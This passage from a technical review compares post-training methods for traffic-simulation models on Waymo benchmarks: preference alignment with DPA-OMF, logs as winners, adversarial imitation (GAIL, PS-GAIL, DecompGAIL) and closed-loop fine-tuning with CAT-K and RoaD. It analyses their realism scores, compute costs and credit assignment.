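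A network that perfectly copied the best half of the rollouts would never produce the worst ones, so copying could work in principle. But 32 examples per scene are a tiny sample of all possible rollouts, and training a network on them also makes similar rollouts more likely.

Tian and Goel conclude that the unpreferred rollouts are an important part of the training signal. Their comparison slightly favours DPA-OMF, because copying used the nearest 32 rollouts, which were somewhat worse on average than the nearest 16 that DPA-OMF counts as preferred. Hejna and colleagues found a similar pattern on six simulated robot-arm tasks, where contrastive preference learning consistently did better than copying the top-scoring rollouts. They chose those rollouts by the true reward, so a poor ranking can't explain the result.

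However, the results depend on how well the pairs are ranked. Training on pairs ranked by ADE brought the rollouts closer to the recorded positions and gave the lowest minADE of the five models, 1.379. But the realism score fell to 0.714, mostly because of a lower movement score. Copying the rollouts with the lowest ADE gave almost the same realism score, 0.715.

### Few pairs, many pairs and drift

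The pairs need no human labels, so a developer can make as many as the available computing power allows. Tian and Goel tested how many pairs this training needs by varying the average number per training scene from about 0.5 to the full 16. With few pairs, the extra training left the model less realistic than the reference model. Its realism score rose as they added pairs and eventually passed the reference model's.

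The KL divergence measured how far the model drifted from the reference model. With 0.5 pairs per scene, the model drifted and became less realistic. With more pairs, realism improved more for the same amount of drift, but the score still began to fall once the model had drifted far enough.

Tian and Goel regard this as over-optimisation, meaning that training optimises a proxy so heavily that the thing it is meant to measure gets worse. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They think a small set of pairs only partly captures what people prefer, and the model exploits the gaps.

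The mathematics of the loss supports this explanation. As the swerving example shows, many policies can fit the same pairs equally well, and each new comparison rules some of them out. Hejna and colleagues tested the effect of extra comparisons by drawing increasing numbers of pairs from the same 5,000 recorded sequences. Performance improved on all but one of the robot-arm tasks.

The rankings also contain no disagreement, because the preference distance always ranks a given pair the same way. If people ranked the pair, some would choose one rollout and some the other, and the loss would be lowest when the model matched their split. Here, the model can always lower its loss on a pair a little more by widening the gap between the two rollouts. The factor $1-P$ makes each update weaker as the gap grows, but never reverses it. Only conflict between different pairs, the limits of a small network,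 and the end of training keep the gap from growing.

Ordinary overfitting could also explain the poor results with few pairs. At 0.5 pairs per scene there are about 240,000 pairs, compared with 7.8 million at 16. If Tian and Goel kept the number of training steps the same, the model saw each pair 32 times as often and may have memorised it. Measuring the preference distance in scenes outside the training set would separate the two explanations, but they don't report it. If the distance kept shrinking in those scenes while realism fell, the model would be over-optimising the distance. If the distance stopped shrinking too, the model would have failed to learn anything general from the pairs.

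The experiment also doesn't show what kind of additional data helps. Sixteen pairs from one scene all depend on the same log, so they probably teach the model less than 16 pairs from different scenes. The plots cover a single small model, and a larger one might need more or fewer pairs. The loss can harm other models too. Pei and colleagues saw realism fall when they trained a SMART model with DPO.

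### What the extra training costs

Tian and Goel state on their project page that preference alignment used 16% as much computation as pre-training, but they give no breakdown. The alignment added 200,000 steps, which is 16.7% of the 1.2 million steps of imitation pre-training, so their figure probably compares only the lengths of the two training runs.

If so, it leaves out the work of making the pairs. Sampling 64 rollouts for each of the 486,995 training scenes produces about 31 million rollouts, which the model has to generate one step at a time. The program then has to compute one transport plan for each agent in each rollout. If scenes averaged 30 agents, that would be about 935 million plans. Tian and Goel don't report how many scenes each training step processes, so we can't tell whether this work is large or small next to the 1.2 million training steps.

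A preference step may also take more computation than an imitation step. An imitation step needs the model's probabilities for one log of each scene, while a preference step needs them for two rollouts. It also needs the reference model's probabilities for both rollouts, although a program can compute these once and store them. If each preference step processes as many pairs as an imitation step processes logs, it could take up to about twice as much computation, or somewhat less if the two rollouts share the work of encoding the scene. The loss also covers whole rollouts at once, which Hejna and colleagues warn takes a lot of memory for long sequences.

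The true figure is therefore probably above 16%, but the method could still take less computation than its alternatives. Sampling and ranking happen only once and can be split across many machines, whereas reinforcement learning usually needs new rollouts throughout training. Skipping the reward model also saves computation. In a test with camera images, Hejna and colleagues' method took 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, while a method that learned a reward first took 16.5 hours and used 9.6 million. Both times cover 200,000 training steps on existing data and exclude data collection, as the 16% seems to.

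### One ranking for a whole scene

Each pair has a single label, but a rollout may contain more than a hundred agents. Working out which of them deserve the praise or blame is the credit assignment problem. Since the agents draw their tokens independently at each step, the log-ratio in the loss is a sum over agents:

$$
\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\mathbf{a}_t\mid\mathbf{a}_{<t},c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathbf{a}_t\mid\mathbf{a}_{<t},c)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^{i}\mid\mathbf{a}_{<t},c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^{i}\mid\mathbf{a}_{<t},c)}
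$$

Every agent's term has the same weight. Suppose that in the preferred rollout a car waits for a pedestrian, while a cyclist two streets away rides off the road. In the unpreferred rollout, the car hits the pedestrian and the cyclist stays on the road. The update makes the car more likely to wait, but it also makes the cyclist more likely to ride off the road.

The model can also lower the loss without changing the behaviour that matters. A scene with 50 agents has 800 tokens over 16 steps. To reach the sum of +2 from the earlier example, the model could make the car's decision to brake 7.4 times as likely. Alternatively, it could raise each token's probability by a quarter of a percent, which would hardly affect the car. Both changes have the same effect on the preferred rollout's side of the loss.

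Such errors should partly average out over many pairs. A cyclist who leaves the road increases the rollout's distance from the log, so this behaviour will appear more often in unpreferred rollouts than in preferred ones. But the signal for any one agent is weak in a busy scene. Suppose that the agents' distances vary independently, by similar amounts and with a normal distribution. DPA-OMF pairs rollouts from the nearest quarter with rollouts from the farthest quarter. A given agent is then closer to the log in the preferred rollout in about 81% of pairs if the scene has five agents, and in about 60% if it has 50. The model can still learn something from millions of pairs at 60%, which may be one more reason why DPA-OMF needs so many.

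Credit assignment might also help explain why the road score improved more than the interaction score. When a car leaves the road, the error appears in the features of the agent whose tokens caused it, but when a car hits a pedestrian, the collision appears in both agents' features, regardless of which one caused it. Tian and Goel don't test this explanation, and their feature weights could have had the same effect.

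In *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2025) show one way to assign credit more precisely, using team battles in the video game StarCraft. They point out that a unit can do better in the losing recording than in the winning one, and that a single label for the team then trains that unit toward its worse play. For each of 500 pairs of recordings, they provided one label for the team and one for each unit. A network trained on these labels ranked another 3,000 pairs and estimated how well each unit had done.

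Kou and colleagues use these estimates as weights in their loss. In the preferred recording, the best units count most, so the policy moves towards their behaviour. In the unpreferred recording, the weights are reversed, so the policy mainly moves away from what the worst units did. When they tested the loss without this reversal, the policy also moved away from what good units did in the unpreferred recording, and the average return (total reward per battle) fell in all four datasets tested, in one case from 9.46 to 6.82.

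The full method had a higher average return than a multi-agent version of contrastive preference learning in 21 of 24 datasets. On one map the return rose from 7.75 to 13.7, but on another it rose only from 6.72 to 6.97, a difference within the reported spread. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because Kou and colleagues credit the improvement to both the weights and the network that ranks new pairs.

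The problem is probably milder in traffic simulation. Kou and colleagues deliberately gave the units in a team policies of different quality, so some were strong and others weak. In DPA-OMF, the same network controls every agent, so an agent that does badly in one rollout does so by chance or because of its situation. But traffic scenes often contain many more agents than the battles Kou and colleagues studied. The preference distance sums over all of them, while the Waymo competition scores at most nine, so a scene's label may depend mostly on agents that don't affect the realism score.

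Since the preference distance is a sum over agents, the program could also rank each agent's own behaviour across the 64 rollouts with almost no extra computation. This would prevent a cyclist's mistake from counting as preferred just because a car elsewhere behaved well. Tian and Goel don't report trying it.

Separate labels would cause a different error when agents affect one another. If a car hits a pedestrian who is crossing normally, the collision increases the pedestrian's distance as well as the car's. Training on the pedestrian's own ranking would then make normal crossing less likely, even though the car was at fault. Another approach is to learn how much each agent contributes to the group's result. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) does this by splitting the value of the group's joint actions among its members, and reports better results than earlier methods on StarCraft battles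 and simulated robots. However, the method assumes that all agents share a goal, which isn't true of two drivers who want the same gap.

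## Treating the log as the winner and the model's output as the loser

DPA-OMF has to rank a model's rollouts before it can build any pairs. A simpler approach is to make the log the winner in every pair and any rollout from the model the loser. This requires no features or weights, and nobody has to decide which of two rollouts is better. Researchers have used this contrast to train chatbots, and adversarial imitation, an older family of methods, turns it into a reward.

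### Self-play fine-tuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model that has already learned to imitate human answers. In each round, the model writes its own answer to every prompt, then trains on pairs with the human answer as the winner and its own answer as the loser. The updated model writes new answers for the next round.

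For traffic, this would mean applying the DPO loss to whole rollouts, with the log as the preferred rollout and $\alpha$ again scaling the log-ratios. The reference model in round $k$ is $\pi_k$, the model at the start of that round.

Training can improve the model even when some good rollouts are marked as losers, because the effect depends on how often a behaviour appears among the winners compared with the losers. Suppose drivers wait for a pedestrian in 80% of the logs of a situation, while the model waits in 50% of its rollouts. Waiting then appears in 80% of the winners and 50% of the losers, so training makes it more likely. Once the model also waits 80% of the time, waiting is equally common in both groups and training no longer favours it. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\alpha$, training stops only when the model's distribution equals that of the data.

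They also derive where each round would end, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. If $p$ is the human distribution,

$$
\pi_{k+1}(\xi\mid c)\ \propto\ \pi_k(\xi\mid c)\left(\frac{p(\xi\mid c)}{\pi_k(\xi\mid c)}\right)^{1/\alpha}
$$

In the pedestrian example, an $\alpha$ of 1 would take the model from 50% to 80% in one round. With an $\alpha$ of 2, it would reach 67% after one round and 74% after two. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, it would jump to 94%, fall back to 50%, and keep alternating. Chen and colleagues note that a larger $\alpha$ makes training more stable as the model approaches the data.

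Chen and colleagues tested the method on a chatbot with seven billion parameters, using 50,000 prompts from its earlier training data. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, whereas more imitation training on the original data added less than one point. After the first round, the chatbot did about as well as a version trained with DPO on roughly 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged. They acknowledge that the human answers limit how good the model can become.

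### Winners from a fine-tuned model

Human answers and a model's answers also differ in ways unrelated to quality, such as verb choice or format. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) warn that a network trained to tell them apart may learn these differences instead of what makes an answer good. They therefore fine-tune the model on the demonstrations and use samples from the fine-tuned model as winners and samples from the original model as losers. Because one model is fine-tuned from the other, their answers should differ mainly in what the fine-tuned model learned from the demonstrations.

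Sun and van der Schaar used these pairs to train a separate reward network. They sampled several answers from the fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 preferred these answers to the model's ordinary ones in 68% of comparisons on a harmlessness task and 93% on a helpfulness task. GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. But publicly available reward models also ranked this method above the alternatives that used demonstrations directly as winners.

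Even so, a model trained directly on pairs in which the demonstration was always the winner did better on both tasks than a model trained with DPO on ordinary preference data.

Tian and Goel object that Sun and van der Schaar's method requires an additional model and doesn't guarantee that every sample from the fine-tuned model is better than every sample from the original. In traffic simulation, the reference model has also already trained on the logs, so fine-tuning it on them again might barely change it. The winners, sampled after fine-tuning, would then look like the losers, sampled before it. Samples from an early stage of imitation training could serve as losers instead, but Tian and Goel didn't test any version of this method.

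### Logs as winners in traffic simulation

Tian and Goel tested pairs in which the log is always the winner. For each scene, they sampled 16 rollouts from the reference model and paired each one with the log, which gave the same number of pairs as DPA-OMF.

| Extra training | Realism score | minADE | Accuracy on ranked rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.721 | 1.398 | Not reported |
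| DPA-OMF | 0.739 | 1.413 | 0.84 |
| Log always wins | 0.720 | 1.539 | 0.52 |

Training with the log as the winner left realism almost unchanged and made minADE worse, which is surprising because the method rewards the log itself. The accuracy column shows how often a model gives the higher probability to the better of two rollouts, where guessing would score 0.50. The preference distance determines which rollout counts as better, and DPA-OMF was trained on rankings from that same distance. Its accuracy of 0.84 therefore shows that it learned those rankings, but doesn't show whether people would agree with them. The realism score is a fairer test, although it shares some features with the preference distance.

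To find out why the method failed, Tian and Goel tracked the probability the model assigned to the logs, to rollouts near them and to rollouts far from them. The logs were much more probable than either group of rollouts throughout training. Training mainly raised the probability of the logs further and left the probabilities of both groups of rollouts roughly unchanged.

The loss can fall in this way without any useful change. If training makes each of the 800 tokens in a 50-agent log about 1.3% more probable, then with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 the model's probability of ranking the log above a rollout whose own probability is unchanged rises from 50% to 73%. But a rollout in which a car hits a pedestrian is as likely as before relative to one in which the car waits.

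Tian and Goel also suggest that this training lowers the probability of all the rollouts, both good and bad, but their curves show little of that. They attribute the failure partly to the high starting probability of the logs. This can't fully explain it, because the loss measures change from the reference model, so every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. Chen and colleagues' chatbot had also been trained on its winning answers beforehand, and it still improved.

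The test used only one set of rollouts, whereas self-play fine-tuning generates new samples every round. More rounds might have helped, but Chen and colleagues got just over half of their total gain from the first. A more important difference may be that each scene has a single log, so all 16 of its pairs have the same winner. Winners and losers balance in the pedestrian example only if the network generalises across similar situations in many scenes. With a small model, it might be easier for training to make each familiar log slightly more probable instead.

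### A network that learned smoothness

In a separate experiment, Tian and Goel trained a discriminator, a network that estimates whether driving comes from a log or from the model. It was right 83% of the time on evaluation data. They then used it to rank rollouts in pairs, as one would to build preference pairs.

The discriminator often ranked smooth rollouts above zig-zagging ones, even when the smooth traffic behaved strangely. In Tian and Goel's example, the cars in one rollout zig-zag but otherwise drive much like people, and the discriminator gave this rollout a 0.19 chance of being preferred. It gave 0.88 to a smoother rollout in which traffic was stuck on the road. They explain that recorded driving is mostly smooth, while the model's output isn't constrained by vehicle physics. The discriminator can therefore use smoothness to tell logs from rollouts with high accuracy, without learning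 much about rarer faults such as leaving the road.

Real cars don't zig-zag, so the discriminator was using a real fault, but it gave this fault more weight than people would. Tian and Goel don't report how often its rankings were wrong, and the experiment may exaggerate the problem for preference training. The preference loss uses the log converted to motion tokens, which would make the log a little less smooth too. If the discriminator was given the original recordings instead, the difference in smoothness was easier to detect than it would be in preference training.

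### Turning the contrast into a reward

In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the discriminator keeps learning along with the policy. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed it as a way to imitate an expert without first working out the expert's reward. The policy $\pi$ and the discriminator $D$ have opposite goals:

$$
\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{logs}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big]
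$$

The discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ came from a log. In each cycle, the current policy generates new rollouts, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the logs. Its scores then serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, which makes the policy's driving harder to distinguish from the recordings.

A common choice of reward is $-\log(1-D)$. With an ideal discriminator, $D$ is the frequency of a situation and action in human driving divided by the sum of its frequencies in human and simulated driving. If people brake at a certain kind of crossing twice as often as simulated drivers do, braking there gets a score of 0.67 and a reward of 1.10. If simulated drivers squeeze past pedestrians ten times as often as people do, squeezing past gets a score of 0.09 and a reward of 0.10. When the two frequencies match everywhere, every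 score is 0.5 and every reward is 0.69, so changing the policy would not increase its reward.

GAIL therefore tries to match the occupancy measure of human driving, as DPA-OMF does. Ho and Ermon point out that a policy that exactly matched a limited set of recordings could never enter a situation absent from them. A discriminator network avoids this by giving similar situations similar scores. It also compares the policy with all the logs together, whereas DPA-OMF compares each rollout with the log of its own scene. A simulated car that turns left where the recorded driver went straight can still get a good score from the discriminator if other drivers turn left in similar places.

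Continuing to train the discriminator also gives some protection against the smoothness problem. If the discriminator rewards smooth paths, the simulated cars become smoother until smoothness is no longer a useful cue, and the discriminator has to rely on another difference, such as leaving the road. This protection fails if the policy can't remove the cue, for example because its motion tokens are too coarse for smooth driving. Tian and Goel's discriminator stayed fixed while it ranked rollouts, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen in GAIL.

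Like ordinary imitation, GAIL trains a policy to reproduce the recordings, including their faults. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) lists this as a weakness of the method.

### From one simulated driver to many

The first models of human drivers trained with GAIL controlled a single car, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) explains why such a model fails when it controls every car. The other vehicles no longer drive as they did in training, which brings back covariate shift, and a small error by one car can disturb the cars around it until many of them fail.

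Parameter-sharing GAIL (PS-GAIL) trains many cars together, using one policy network for all of them and one discriminator to score them. The cars can still behave differently because each receives its own view of the road. Sharing the network also lets it learn from every car's experience.

Training many cars at once is difficult because each car's surroundings change whenever the policy changes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore started with few simulated cars, added ten every 200 training iterations, and used 100 in the final phase. They also replaced the usual discriminator with one that estimates an optimal transport distance between human and simulated driving. The data came from 45 minutes of recordings on each of two American highways, so the task had no crossings or pedestrians.

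PS-GAIL produced fewer collisions and road departures than single-car GAIL, but both faults remained, along with hard braking. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019) reduced these faults by adding hand-set rewards to those from the discriminator. This improved the imitation, but someone again had to decide which behaviour to punish.

### Blaming a driver for the neighbours' mistakes

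*DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, October 2025) traces much of PS-GAIL's instability to the information its discriminator receives. Suppose a red car drives normally while a green car nearby hits a yellow one. The discriminator scores the red car from a view that includes all three. Crashes are rare in the logs, so it classifies the view as simulated and gives the red car a low reward despite its normal driving.

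More neighbours make this worse. Five neighbours form 10 pairs among themselves and 20 form 190, and each pair can affect the red car's score without depending much on what the red car does. DPA-OMF has a similar problem because it gives the whole scene a single label, which can penalise a car for another car's crash.

DecompGAIL gives the discriminator less information. One part scores each agent's movement against the map alone, and another scores it against each neighbour separately. Neither part receives the information needed to judge how two neighbours interact with each other. If $S_i$ is agent $i$'s scene score and $I_{ij}$ its interaction score with neighbour $j$, the reward is

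$$
r_i = -\log(1-S_i)-\sum_{j} w_{ij}\log(1-I_{ij}),\qquad w_{ij}=10\,e^{-d_{ij}/2.5}
$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two agents, presumably in metres. A neighbour 2.5 metres away has a weight of 3.7, and one 10 metres away has a weight of 0.18, so the reward depends mostly on the closest road users.

Because all the terms are positive, this weighting raises the reward for moving closer to someone unless the interaction score falls far enough. Suppose a car passes a pedestrian at 4 metres, with an interaction score of 0.5. At 2 metres, the weight more than doubles, and the pass earns less only if its score is below about 0.27. A good discriminator may well give such a low score to a pass that people would rarely make, but a slightly unusual one could go without a penalty.

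Separating the map from the neighbours also removes some useful information. Whether a driver should yield often depends on both the other car and the road layout, but neither part of the discriminator compares the driver's behaviour with both. A car that pulls out without the right of way but avoids a near miss could therefore score well on each part.

Guo and colleagues then add part of each neighbour's reward to the agent's own, again giving less weight to neighbours farther away. This is meant to stop agents from improving their own driving at the expense of others. It partly reverses the separation, because a car can again lose reward when a close neighbour drives badly.

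### What DecompGAIL improved

Guo and colleagues started from a small SMART model after imitation training and evaluated each version on 880 of Waymo's validation scenes.

| Version | Realism score | Movement | Interaction | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 0.7836 | 0.5077 | 0.8204 | 0.8926 |
| PS-GAIL | 0.7674 | 0.4830 | 0.8012 | 0.8864 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7889 | 0.5148 | 0.8283 | 0.8948 |
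| Without scene scores | 0.7801 | 0.5053 | 0.8248 | 0.8795 |
| Without interaction scores | 0.7772 | 0.5043 | 0.8132 | 0.8869 |
| Equal weight for all neighbours | 0.7819 | 0.5140 | 0.8153 | 0.8921 |
| Without neighbours' rewards | 0.7871 | 0.5146 | 0.8258 | 0.8930 |

PS-GAIL made the model less realistic than imitation alone. DecompGAIL raised the realism score by 0.0053, mostly through better interaction, and the collision part of the score rose from 0.967 to 0.984. DPA-OMF gained mainly on the road score. Removing either kind of score used in DecompGAIL's training, or weighting all neighbours equally, made the result worse than before adversarial training, so that training helped only when these parts were used together.

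The neighbours' rewards added 0.0018. Ahmadi and colleagues' standard error of 0.0003 for the full validation set implies a standard error of about 0.002 for 880 scenes. An effect this small could therefore be due to chance, even though Guo and colleagues tested every version on the same scenes.

On the competition's test scenes, DecompGAIL scored 0.7864, the highest of the nine leaderboard results that Guo and colleagues list as of 24 September 2025. SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 and the basic small SMART model 0.7814. DecompGAIL's lead over SMART-R1 is tiny, but its lead over the basic model is close to the gain on the validation scenes. Its minADE was 1.42 metres, higher than SMART-R1's 1.29 and the basic model's 1.39. Guo and colleagues attribute the higher minADE to the method matching the general pattern of human driving instead of the recorded positions.

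### Is adversarial training too unstable and costly?

Tian and Goel reject adversarial imitation for post-training because it is known to be unstable and to need a lot of compute. They cite earlier research on adversarial networks for this and didn't run generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) themselves. When they treated the log as the winner, they applied the preference loss to a fixed set of rollouts, so the poor result isn't evidence against GAIL.

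The results for PS-GAIL support the concern about stability. Guo and colleagues gave its discriminator information on 5, 10 or all neighbours within 60 metres, and its scores became more erratic and lower on average as more neighbours were included. DecompGAIL's scores stayed near 0.5 with all neighbours included, and its realism improved steadily during training. The two methods otherwise used the same set-up, so this is good evidence that the choice of inputs caused much of the instability.

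A standard remedy for unstable discriminators is a gradient penalty, which stops their scores from changing too sharply between similar inputs. Three such penalties raised PS-GAIL's realism score to between 0.7706 and 0.7776, still below the model's score before adversarial training. The same penalties lowered DecompGAIL's score. Guo and colleagues explain that a small movement can turn a near miss into a collision, so a discriminator must be able to change its score abruptly.

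The added training time seems moderate for a single run. DecompGAIL's imitation training took about 44 hours on eight H800 graphics processors, and its adversarial stage took another 10, or 23% as long, although each pass through the data took more than three times as long as in imitation training. Those 10 hours include generating new rollouts at every training step, whereas DPA-OMF's reported 16% probably excludes the work of sampling and ranking rollouts.

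Finding the right settings could take longer than the final run. Guo and colleagues tried 16 combinations of weights for the interaction scores and another 16 for the neighbours' rewards. If each trial took the full 10 hours, the search would have taken 320 hours, about seven times as long as imitation training. DPA-OMF also has settings to choose, including five feature weights, and Tian and Goel don't report how much computation they used to choose them.

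Neither team applied both methods to the same model. DPA-OMF's gain of 0.018 and DecompGAIL's gain of 0.005 are hard to compare because DPA-OMF started from a weaker model with more room to improve, and the two results use different versions of the realism score. Running DPA-OMF on the small SMART model under the 2025 rules would give a direct comparison and show whether ranked rollouts can improve interaction as much as a learned reward does.

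## Choosing among the model's own candidate actions

DPA-OMF labels whole rollouts, so its labels don't show which of an agent's 16 tokens caused a fault. CAT-K (Closest Among Top-K) and CRAFT (Contextual Preference Alignment Framework for Traffic Simulation) instead work one step at a time, favouring some of the model's most probable tokens over others. CAT-K does this during training and changes the model's parameters. CRAFT, by Wang and colleagues, does it while the simulation runs, steering the simulator away from bad actions without changing the simulator itself.

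### How CAT-K teaches a model to get back on course

CAT-K starts from a reference model that has finished imitation training. Each training scene begins in its logged state, and the model then moves every agent itself. For each agent at each step, the program does the following:

1. It lists the K tokens that the model considers most probable.
2. It moves the agent with whichever of these tokens ends nearest to the agent's next logged position.
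3. It searches the full list for the token that would bring the agent nearest to that logged position from where it is now, and records this token as the label.

In symbols, the executed token $a_t^i$ and the label $\hat{a}_t^i$ of agent $i$ at step $t$ are

$$
a_t^i = \underset{a\,\in\,\mathrm{top}_K(\pi_\theta)}{\arg\min}\ d\big(f(s_t^i,a),\,s_{t+1}^{i,*}\big), \qquad \hat{a}_t^i = \underset{a\,\in\,V}{\arg\min}\ d\big(f(s_t^i,a),\,s_{t+1}^{i,*}\big)
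$$

Here $s_t^i$ is the agent's current state in the rollout, $f(s_t^i,a)$ is its state after token $a$, $s_{t+1}^{i,*}$ is its next logged state and $V$ is the full list of tokens. The distance $d$ is the average gap between matching corners of the two bounding boxes, so it also reflects the agent's heading. The model then trains on the labels with the same loss as in imitation. The only difference is that the states come from the model's own rollout.

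Suppose the list has three tokens and K is 2. All three tokens move a car forwards by the same distance, but one also shifts it 0.3 metres left and another shifts it 0.3 metres right. In the log, the driver moves 0.3 metres left to give a pedestrian on the right more room, then drives straight on.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logged position after the step | 0.3 m left | 0.3 m left |
| Probability of left, straight, right | 10%, 60%, 30% | 30%, 50%, 20% |
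| Two most probable tokens | Straight, right | Straight, left |
| Executed token | Straight | Left |
| Car's position after the step | Centre | 0.3 m left |
| Label | Left | Left |
| Loss for this label | 2.30 | 1.20 |

At step 1, the token for moving left isn't among the top two, so the car goes straight and ends up 0.3 metres from its logged position. At step 2, the label is to move left from there. Ordinary imitation would have put the car back on its logged path before step 2, with "straight" as the label, so the model would never have trained on moving over late.

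CAT-K needs no ranking, reward or rule about collisions to correct drift, because drift is distance from the log and the log supplies a position to return to. But it treats an error of 0.3 metres the same way whether the car is beside a pedestrian or an empty verge. That may be why CAT-K didn't reduce collisions among all moving agents in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

### Following the log or the model

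The value of K determines how closely the training rollouts follow the log. When K is 1, the agent always takes the model's most probable token, however far that leads from the log. Raising K to the length of the list makes the agent follow the log as closely as the tokens allow, which is ordinary imitation. Zhang and colleagues compared several values on 880 validation scenes, using a small SMART model with 2,048 tokens.

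| Further training | Realism score | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.7581 | 1.315 |
| More imitation | 0.7590 | 1.304 |
| K = 1 | 0.6361 | 1.870 |
| K = 5 | 0.7423 | 1.468 |
| K = 16 | 0.7604 | 1.337 |
| K = 32 | 0.7616 | 1.311 |
| K = 40 | 0.7617 | 1.300 |
| K = 64 | 0.7602 | 1.303 |

Small values of K make the model much worse, probably because many of the 2,048 tokens describe almost the same movement. The top five may therefore contain nothing close to what the driver did. For K from 16 to 64, the scores differ by less than the standard error expected for 880 scenes, about 0.002, so the exact value hardly matters in this range.

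For a planner that drives a single car, the best K was 2 or 3, out of 16 possible movements. At K = 8, the planner's collision rate rose from 5.7% to 7.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower optimum to the self-driving car's less varied behavior.

### A small model ahead of a large one

On the 2024 leaderboard, the seven-million-parameter SMART model scored 0.7702 after CAT-K, up from 0.7591 originally and ahead of the 102-million-parameter version at 0.7614. However, Zhang and colleagues had also improved the imitation stage with a new token list and better training settings. These changes alone raised the small model's score to 0.7671, above the large model's even before CAT-K.

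CAT-K itself added 0.0031, which is unlikely to be chance on a test set of almost 45,000 scenes. Zhang and colleagues point out that this exceeds the 0.0023 gained by making the original model 14 times larger. They didn't apply their other improvements to the large model, so the comparison doesn't show how well a well-tuned large model would perform.

The extra training took about 25 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, compared with 32 hours for imitation. Less training may be enough, because when Ahmadi and colleagues trained their own CAT-K model, its realism score peaked within the first of several passes through the data and then levelled off. Pei and colleagues use CAT-K to train SMART-R1 after imitation and before reinforcement learning.

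### When the log is no longer a sensible target

If the recorded driver turned left but the simulated car went straight on, a training label set to the token nearest the log would steer the car across the junction towards a road it has already passed. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of such labels by drawing at random from the five most probable tokens during training, instead of choosing the one nearest the log. The realism score fell from 0.7581 to 0.6478, and discarding rollouts that had strayed too far raised it only to 0.6860.

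CAT-K avoids most of these cases by keeping each agent near its logged path, but it doesn't check whether the label still makes sense. If the left turn isn't among the top K tokens, the car goes straight but still receives labels from the left turn.

When road users affect one another, even a small deviation from the log can make the logged behaviour wrong to imitate. Suppose that in the log a car crosses two metres behind a cyclist, and in the rollout the cyclist is two metres behind its logged position. The car's labels still lead to its own logged position, which the cyclist now occupies. The cyclist's labels would make it speed up, but no label would make the car brake. Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *RoaD* that all methods of this kind assume the logged behaviour remains good after small deviations.

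One remedy is to omit the label. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a method that trains driving software on its own rollouts but drops every state after the first infraction or, in some scenes, every state more than four metres from the logged path. If a remaining state has no sensible target, the model receives only penalties, such as one for planning to come within 0.3 metres of a road edge.

### Rollouts as their own labels

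RoaD, short for Rollouts as Demonstrations, chooses actions the same way as CAT-K but trains the model on the tokens it executed instead of on recovery labels. In the three-token example, the label at step 1 would be "straight" instead of "left", while the label at step 2 would still be "left". RoaD therefore raises the probability of tokens that were already likely and led towards the log, but it can't teach the model a token that wasn't among the candidates.

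On the 2025 leaderboard, RoaD scored 0.7847 and CAT-K scored 0.7846. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues compare these results with a score of 0.7591 for the unmodified small SMART model, but that score appears to come from the 2024 rules. Guo and colleagues list the same model at 0.7814 for 2025, so both methods probably improve on it by about 0.003.

CAT-K generates new rollouts at every training step. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues tested whether RoaD could work with rollouts generated only once. On 2% of the validation scenes, the score rose from 0.7653 to 0.7664 with a single set of rollouts and to 0.7673 when the rollouts were continually regenerated. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

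The evidence is clearer for a camera-based driving model tested in reconstructions of real scenes, where RoaD cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 5.25% to 2.39%. When the researchers removed the log's guidance and trained the model on its own unselected rollouts, the rate was 5.76%. The improvement therefore depends on using the log to choose among the rollouts, which aren't useful labels by themselves.

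*RIFT* (2025) proposes a reinforcement learning method for traffic simulation and criticises CAT-K because its need for expert demonstrations limits how far it can scale. RoaD has the same limit because it also needs a log of the scene to steer towards.

A trained teacher model can replace the recorded log as the source of labels. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPTED* that labels based on the log become more biased the further a model strays from it. They let a camera-based model drive freely and use the teacher, which receives the exact map and the positions of other road users, to choose what to do from each state. Their scene score combines progress along the route with avoiding failures such as collisions. For one driving model, the score rose from 26.5% to 41.8% with the teacher, compared with 32.9% when the labels led back to the log.

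The teacher's advantage is smaller than these scores suggest. The same model had at-fault collisions in 23.4% of scenes with the teacher and 17.1% with the log. Da Col and colleagues explain that the model also drove further with the teacher, and the distance per infraction was almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.42 kilometres. Their log-based version also implemented only part of RoaD, because the driving models they used produce a single plan, with no other candidates to choose from. The teacher learned from hand-written rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

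### Training an evaluator to steer the simulator

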